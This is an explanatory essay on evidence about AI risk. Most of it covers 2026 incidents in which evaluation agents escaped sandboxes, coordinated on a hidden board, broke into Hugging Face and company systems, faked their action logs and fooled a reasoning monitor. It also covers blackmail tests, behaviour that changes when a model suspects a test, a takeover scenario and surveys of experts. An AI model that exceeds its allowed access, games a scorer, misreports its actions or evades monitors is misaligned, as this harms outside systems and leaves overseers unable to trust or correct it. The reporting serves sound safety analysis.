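Anthropic built the scenario behind the 96% figure so that Claude Opus 4 had a strong reason to act, damaging information to use, and few harmless ways to reach its goal. Real offices rarely combine these conditions, and a model working in one can ask its users questions. The test shows what a model may do under pressure but provides little evidence of how often that pressure will arise. The 96% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an office assistant running on Claude Opus 4 would blackmail its boss.

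Models can also recognize tests, and a model that behaves better when it suspects one will look safer in the laboratory than it is. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. Upstox reports a similar but weaker pattern in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally became more compliant when it suspected an evaluation. Anthropic called the effect "moderate" and did not think it had hidden important problems.

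Tests can also be biased in the other direction, making a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that treats a scenario as fiction may do things it would refuse to do to real people. Researchers can't correct for both biases unless they know how the model interprets its situation. They can ask it or read its chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before acting), but neither method is fully reliable. In 2026 several companies got a different kind of evidence when models they were testing attacked real systems.

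### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. In a set of tests called ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got around both limits. They left messages for one another on an improvised message board, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Later they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

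OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

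Many of the agents had received a task that was impossible to complete as instructed, because the flaw they were supposed to use didn't give access to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board during the incident came from those 198. Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they tried to fool it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting a calculated flag.

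The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR examined 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% quickly took part, though some perhaps only briefly. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human.

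In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent also tampered with the record of its own actions, making it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to trick the scorer rather than people. But a human investigator would have relied on the same records.

#### How long it took people to notice

OpenAI could have caught this much earlier. In late May, during training, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize how significant that was. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By July 8, agents had set up a new board.

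Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion three days later, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, and the company linked the intrusion to its models the next day. It then stopped the tests and locked away the research model. People could still stop the agents, but nobody at OpenAI did so for eleven days after the new board appeared, because nobody there knew what was happening.

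OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. In a later experiment, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. That is reassuring for ordinary users, but the least restricted agents were the ones inside the company, so it can't be assumed that the riskiest models get the most supervision.

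METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's, but it has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and covered the period up to July 13, so they did not examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI chose those dates and could remove confidential material, although METR says it disclosed every important redaction. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and copies of that model had joined the attack. METR caught the model making errors and couldn't rule out that it had sometimes misled the investigators.

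### Anthropic's correction

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during similar exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. The company mostly blamed the test setup, judging the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise.

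In September Anthropic withdrew much of that defence. It now described four incidents and attributed them to two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic tested this explanation by rerunning the model from points midway through the incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the environment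 was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognize it as real.

In the July account, an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real. Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better. But when Anthropic later re-ran the model from earlier points, the attack usually continued, so the model may have stopped by luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. It became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that it didn't.

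Anthropic's figures also show how much depends on the choice of denominator. The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet:

141,006 ÷ 6 ≈ 23,500

That is one harmful run in about 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the crucial situation as a test, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm in about 80% of runs. The first rate is low mostly because models seldom ended up in that situation, so a company that runs millions of agents needs to know both rates.

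Newer models did better in the rebuilt test. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 engaged in the harmful behaviour about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were correct, so it is unclear how they would act in a real one. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning.

Two of its other findings are more worrying. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its monitoring systems, which reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion, that nothing was real. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new safeguard that stops an attempted escape before the action runs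 and alerts a person.

### Other cases from 2026

Incidents also occurred at outside testers that summer. An Anthropic model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to Liu and Gold's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*. This went further than the Hugging Face agents' deception, which was mainly aimed at software. The institute also caught OpenAI models in unauthorized activity on July 28, and OpenAI says it contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. A day later, the security company Irregular, which had also built the exercises in Anthropic's incidents, told OpenAI that a faulty setup had given OpenAI's models internet access too.

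In October Anthropic disclosed a milder but broader set of problems. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, both in tests and in internal use. Some of the sites belonged to government agencies, according to Moon (2026) in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A police tip form has little to do with a hacking exercise, so these cases suggest that working around obstacles is a more general tendency.

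### Did any of them seek power?

| Finding | Acted outside its instructions? | Sought power for its own ends? | Did people lose the ability to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | yes, in many runs | tried to avoid replacement | no, the company was fictional |
| Model that learned to cheat, 2025 | yes | no clear sign; it sabotaged safety tools | no |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | yes, knowingly | sought access and credentials, mainly to pass a test | no, but OpenAI took eleven days to notice |
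| Anthropic's four hacking incidents | yes, though the instructions set no clear limits | no goal beyond the task | no, but Anthropic found them only afterward |
| Claude on real websites | yes, it worked around restrictions | no sign of it | no |

Whether the Hugging Face agents sought power depends on what "for its own ends" means. METR sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 66 were interested more broadly in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. Some volunteered for experiments that would ruin their own chances of passing so the group could learn something. An AI produced these counts by reading the agents' chains of thought, and METR had no time to check them in detail, so Anthropic's lesson about taking a model's word applies here too.

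Still, this looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. OpenAI did not intend its agents to try to fool the scorer, but they did, and they gained unauthorized access to do it. Mythos 5 likewise tried to obtain money to get past an obstacle. Hadshar's finding that there were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking is therefore out of date, at least if temporarily gaining unauthorized access counts. None of these incidents is an example if the term means seeking lasting control over people. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody has shown that they would have pursued anything more after passing it.

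Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, giving her own view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had expected a few agents stealing answers, but found a large group cooperating on projects that outlasted any one member. She argues that another jump of that size might produce agents that try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could bring later models into it and weaken the systems meant to catch them, while the company handed over more and more of its work to AI.

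Cotra's 50% is her impression of how far AI systems have come, not a probability. The remaining distance may be harder, because hiding for months from a company that is actively searching is much more demanding than going unnoticed for eleven days by one that isn't. One reader of her essay offered a simpler interpretation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and that communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do it. That probably describes the motive accurately, but it isn't very reassuring, because the argument that AI could take over never required any other motive. In late August 2026, Cotra predicted that leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation of this kind within six months.

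### The International AI Safety Report and what came after it

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, was published in February 2026, before any of these incidents became public. It concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. The best agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations.

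The later incidents exposed much the same gaps in the evidence that the report identifies. One is that tests before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use, as Anthropic learned from Mythos 5. It was also unclear whether misbehaviour in artificial scenarios would occur outside them. The Hugging Face attack shows that it can when agents have weakened safeguards and impossible tasks. We still don't know how often it happens among the hundreds of millions of people who use AI with safeguards on, because the detailed investigations all concern companies' internal tests.

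Bengio and colleagues named ability, tendency and opportunity as the three conditions for a loss of control. The agents at OpenAI had the opportunity and, once they were on the message board, the tendency to break rules together. They also had more ability than the report attributed to AI systems at the start of the year, since they took over part of the company's research infrastructure. But they lost access as soon as people identified them and shut them out.

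All but one of the known incidents happened after the report came out. The exception is Anthropic's fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic discovered the intrusion in August.

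## What do experts' surveys and percentages show?

Laboratory tests and incidents don't show how likely AI is to destroy civilization, so people who want a number usually turn to experts. They most often quote 5%, which comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023, the group tried to contact everyone who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers took part. The median answer, with half the answers on either side, was a 5% chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

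Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines turned this into a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question was about existential risk, which includes more than extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear how much of the 5% is literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments.

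### Four wordings

AI Impacts asked about disaster in four ways. Nearly all respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked them to assume that such machines will exist and to estimate how likely the long-run result is to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three other wordings, chosen at random.

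| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. Even on the "extremely bad" question, which has the lowest mean, one researcher in ten answered 25% or more. Researchers disagree so much that a single figure such as 5% is a poor summary of their views.

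The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the researchers asked about losing control gave a median twice as high as those asked the general question. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and the 3.2-point gap between the means is larger than chance would usually produce. Naming a cause probably raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to picture.

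Wording had an even bigger effect on dates. In the researchers' combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Some respondents named the year by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for years that AI Impacts had chosen, and their answers implied 34 years. Since a change of format can double a forecast, the difference between 5% and 10% should carry little weight.

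The median estimate for "extremely bad" outcomes also stayed at 5% across the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and researchers moved their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier, yet their mean risk estimate fell from 14% to 9%. A skeptic could conclude that people write "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its FAQ lists the results as "coming soon".

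### How a 5% median and a 3% share can both be true

A larger survey seems to contradict all this. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers, collected in the summer of 2024. Only 3% of those who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, summed up the finding in the headline of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering that "our survey suggests not".

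The two results are compatible because the questions are different. A researcher could see a 5% chance that AI ends in human extinction some day and a 95% chance that it floods the next election with false news. If she named false news as her main worry, her answers would match AI Impacts' 5% median, but she would not be counted in the 3%. AI Impacts' respondents showed similar priorities when asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme", more than for any other scenario.

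The 3% also sounds lower than it is, because O'Donovan's team sorted the answers into about 50 categories. The largest, malicious use, got only 10.6%, and existential risk got 3.4%, close to bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%). People asked an open question about one worry tend to give the first that comes to mind, so a low percentage doesn't show that they are unconcerned. Few researchers named privacy, for example, but when the same researchers could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, the use of people's data without consent was among their top three.

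Some neighbouring categories also overlap with existential risk. "Alignment and control" got 4.0%, "advanced AI" 2.0%, unspecified "safety" 1.6% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. An answer could fall into as many as three categories, so adding them up gives only a ceiling:

3.4% + 4.0% + 2.0% + 1.6% + 1.0% = 12.0%

Even 12% would be a small minority, and O'Donovan and colleagues are right that few AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. Most are optimistic, with 87% saying that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. But optimists can still think disaster has more than a tiny chance. Among AI Impacts' respondents, 68% thought a good outcome from high-level machine intelligence was more likely than a bad one, and nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

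### The answer depends on who is in the room

Researchers who publish at AI conferences are only one group of people called experts. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees before the meeting to estimate the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine leaders of existential-risk and AI safety work let the organizers publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%. The median was 25%, five times AI Impacts' figure. A high median was predictable, because people who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to build careers on it. In their comments, some respondents treated extinction and disempowerment as separate outcomes. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

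An interested audience can give even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted AI Impacts' general wording. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. The question differed slightly from AI Impacts' version, and more than two years of AI progress had passed, but the main difference was probably that the respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

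Severin Field (2025) surveyed a more mixed group of 111 people, mostly academics in AI, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Because those shares add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of the group must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since someone can think a danger deserves attention and also that other people exaggerate it.

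| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 15% | chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | median 5% (10% on one wording) |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | about 4% | greatest single worry | 3% named existential risk |
| Field | 111 AI experts | 10% | should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
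| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | – | chance of catastrophe within five years, for each of 24 AI risks | above 10% for 18 of them |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work | – | chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | median 25% |

No two rows ask the same thing, so averaging the results into one "expert view" would be meaningless.

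### Did AI Impacts get the answer it was looking for?

Some researchers think AI Impacts' questions were leading. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some assume someone will build high-level machine intelligence. The "extremely bad" question does assume this, but the other three don't, and their medians were at least as high, so the assumption can't explain the 5%.

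Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey and complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. But when AI Impacts did specify a cause, the inability to control AI, respondents gave higher estimates. A full threat model might have had a different effect, since respondents would have had to consider every step that has to succeed, but nobody has tried this on a sample of that size.

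Critics also object to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that much of the survey's funding went to paying participants $50 each, to attract people who wouldn't otherwise take part. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to introduce it again to please the funder. Funding could still have a subtler influence on which questions seem worth asking.

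The harder problem is the 85% who didn't answer. If worried researchers were keener to take part, the median would be too high. AI Impacts has several replies:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.
- About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people left in annoyance when extinction came up.
- Only about 10% said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many could have come from the AI safety community.
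- Among people who had given that subject little or no thought, the median was still 5%.

The last reply is the best one, since people who can barely remember thinking about a subject are unlikely to have filled in a long questionnaire out of interest in it. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspected that busy senior people would be missing from the survey, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) found that seniority made little difference to the risk estimates. Mitchell's other complaint, that AI Impacts left out AI ethics conferences, still stands.

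It is also possible to work out what the survey shows even if every missing researcher disagrees. Of the 2,704 people who answered the "extremely bad" question, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance:

2,704 × 57.8% ≈ 1,560 people

1,560 ÷ 18,459 working addresses ≈ 8%

So at least 8% of the researchers AI Impacts emailed take the danger seriously by this standard, even if everyone who didn't reply would have answered zero. This shows that some people who work on AI are worried, but not that half of them are.

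O'Donovan's survey is more exposed to the same problem. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that figure counts everyone who started the survey. The analysis includes responses from 4,260 of the 99,516 people invited (4.3%), and the team paid no one for taking part. AI Impacts points this out when defending its own survey. O'Donovan's team acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

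### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field found that the least concerned participants were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Sixty-three percent of his respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the term. (His abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match his table.) He suggests that communication about AI safety should begin by teaching these concepts.

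The causation could just as well run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary than people who find it silly. People who can define astrological terms are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. About 9% of Field's respondents, or around ten people, were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Their choice of career may explain both their knowledge of the terms and their worry.

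In AI Impacts' data, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who had thought about them little. If ignorance were the main reason for low concern, the difference should be larger. Those who had thought little about the subject still gave 5%, so people don't need to study the arguments to give an estimate that high.

Separating the two explanations would require choosing at random who hears the arguments. Field tried this on a small scale. He gave each participant one of four short readings, three warnings about AI and one ordinary news article about it, and asked for their views before and after. With 111 participants, each reading had about 28 people, too few to detect anything but a large effect, and a few minutes of reading teaches people little anyway. A forecasting tournament in 2022 gave participants months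 to consider the arguments.

### A tournament on the end of the world

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The participants made forecasts, read one another's reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

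The tournament defined extinction more strictly than most surveys do. It meant a world population below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, and disempowerment didn't count. Grace and colleagues' journal article gives the median chance, in each group, that AI causes this by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% range for the median |
|---|---|---|
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |
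| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. There were few AI experts, so the ranges overlap slightly and the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Experts and superforecasters also differed on extinction from any cause by 2100, for which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

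The superforecasters had months to hear the arguments from people with a reason to be persuasive, and their estimates still ended up far below 1%. That counts against the idea that skeptics just haven't heard the arguments. The experts also largely kept their views after debating skeptics, which counts against explaining their concern by a lack of such contact. Both groups may have had other reasons not to change their estimates. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and that may have kept some forecasters close to that number.

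#### What happened to their other predictions

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but the forecasters also made short-term predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks 38 that have come due. On AI, both groups expected much slower progress than the world got. Here are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
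|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the experts' better forecasts on AI are not a strong reason for superforecasters to defer to them. Experts were further off on green technology, for instance. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast. Individual forecasters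 in both groups failed to beat two crude methods: assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend.

The institute found that the forecasters who were most accurate on short-term questions gave extinction risks no higher or lower, on the whole, than the least accurate. It had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust.

The superforecasters' wrong forecasts about AI still matter for some of their extinction estimates. They gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while the experts gave 9%. The median doesn't show why individual superforecasters gave low estimates. Those who put extinction at 0.38% because powerful AI seemed far off now have good reason to go higher, but those who did so because they thought almost nothing could reduce humanity to 5,000 people, much as RAND's researchers argued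 about nuclear war, have less reason to change.

### The newest panels

All the tournament's forecasts were made before ChatGPT's release, so recent panels deserve more weight on questions that depend on AI's capabilities. The largest recent one with published numbers is from Saeri and colleagues, who surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, will lead to catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. Even with practical safeguards, they put each of the 24 risks above 5%.

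These numbers look far more alarming than a 5% chance of extinction at any time in the future, mostly because $100 billion in losses can count as a catastrophe here. The figures are also means, which a few high answers can raise, as they did in AI Impacts' survey.

A quick calculation shows why nobody should add them together or treat them as separate forecasts. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

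1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 71%

The risks aren't independent, and one AI-designed weapon could count under two of them, so the experts' estimates imply a lower total. The experts also judged the risks one at a time, and perhaps few of them would have endorsed the total. People's reluctance to give any single risk a probability as low as 0.5% could push the total up, which is the reverse of Yudkowsky's multiple stage fallacy.

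The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people over three years, so it can show who changed their mind, unlike a survey that draws a new sample each year. In early results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's first return to that question, in 2026.

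LEAP asked its most relevant questions in its ninth round. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked for the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly from AI. These questions are better than most because they set a minimum death toll, leave out "disempowerment", which respondents interpret in different ways, and let readers see how much of a person's pessimism is about AI in particular.

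Even careful forecasters can misread their own survey. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first LEAP report after a reader noticed a problem with one question, according to comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would later judge events, but the report presented their answers as the probability of the events. A forecaster who is sure that AI will advance quickly, but expects 40% of her colleagues to deny it afterward, would give very different answers about the panel's judgment and about the events themselves.

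### Do the percentages mean anything?

Some people who give these estimates have little confidence in them. Hinton, whose own estimates are widely reported, says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that people can keep AI under control by limiting its power, make the most developed case against using these percentages. They say that neither past frequencies nor a tested model supports the estimates. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of millions of other drivers. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, though it has never done so, because their model of its orbit has been right about other asteroids. There is no record of earlier superintelligences and no theory that has correctly predicted what one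 would do. Calculations like Carlsmith's don't solve this problem, because every number that goes into them is itself a judgment. The resulting percentage expresses a feeling, but a policymaker who sees "5%" may mistake it for a figure based on past records, like the insurer's.

There is evidence that these estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, some college graduates estimated AI's existential risk as a percentage. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts replies that this effect has been found only once, and that a researcher who means 0.0001% would enter 0 or 1, not 5. That is a fair point about its own respondents, who are used to numbers. AI Impacts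 could easily test it by giving half its next sample the lightning example.

A good track record can't rescue the forecasts either. Suppose Ana gives AI a 1% chance of causing a disaster by 2035 and Ben gives it 5%, and 2035 arrives without one. Ana had put 99% on that outcome and Ben 95%, so the evidence favours her by

0.99 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.04

An observer who began with equal trust in both would now trust Ana 51% to 49%. It would take about 73 results like this, on independent questions, to favour her by 20 to 1. The disaster would favour Ben by 5 to 1, but there might be no survivors to compare the estimates. Years of survival are therefore very weak evidence about whether 1% or 5% was the better estimate, although they would be strong evidence against an estimate of 90%.

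The usual reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the guess. AI Impacts argues that policy decisions are bets on the future anyway, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Imagine a government considering a $50 billion safeguard that would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. Counting only the money, it breaks even when the chance of disaster is

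$50 billion ÷ (50% × $10,000 billion) = 1%

A government that turns the safeguard down is acting as if the chance were below 1%, whether or not any minister ever says so.

This shows that decisions imply probabilities, but not that a survey can supply them. In the example, the superforecasters' 0.38% would lead the government to reject the safeguard and the AI experts' 3% would lead it to accept, and there is no good way to choose between them. (Both figures are for extinction, which would cost far more than $10 trillion, but the same problem arises whenever the threshold falls between two estimates.) If a measure is worth its cost at both 0.3% and 5%, the government doesn't need the exact figure. O'Donovan and colleagues add that demanding a single number hides the uncertainty and variety that scientists would otherwise express.

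According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, but outsiders hear a safety alarm, as they would if an aircraft maker gave the same odds of disaster for its next plane. The outsiders' reaction is reasonable if the number is meant as a literal probability. A speaker who only means "I have no idea, and it could be very bad" would be clearer using those words.

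Estimates become more useful when forecasters also say what they expect to see along the way. Experts gave the mathematics gold medal an 8.6% chance and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Both estimates were low, but when the medal came, the result favoured the experts by about 3.7 to 1. That one result is stronger evidence for choosing between the two groups' views of AI progress than 30 disaster-free outcomes would be for choosing between Ana's and Ben's views. Forecasters could be asked similar questions about danger, such as whether an AI system will, by a given date, keep a hidden operation running inside a company for a month. People who put extinction at 0.4% and people who put it at 25% should disagree about some of those questions, and the answers would arrive while there is still time to change course.

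## What did the 2026 warnings from inside AI companies add?

The 2026 warnings came from people who work at the companies building the most capable models, a much smaller group than the AI researchers covered by the surveys. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter under their own names, asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. By September there were more than 1,300 signatories, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

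Unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023, the letter made a specific request. Its 1,100 signers were not necessarily forecasting extinction, since someone could want slower development because of cyberattacks or lost jobs, but forecasts of extinction did come in September.

### Six days in September

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his best-known claim, that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that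 many executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private.

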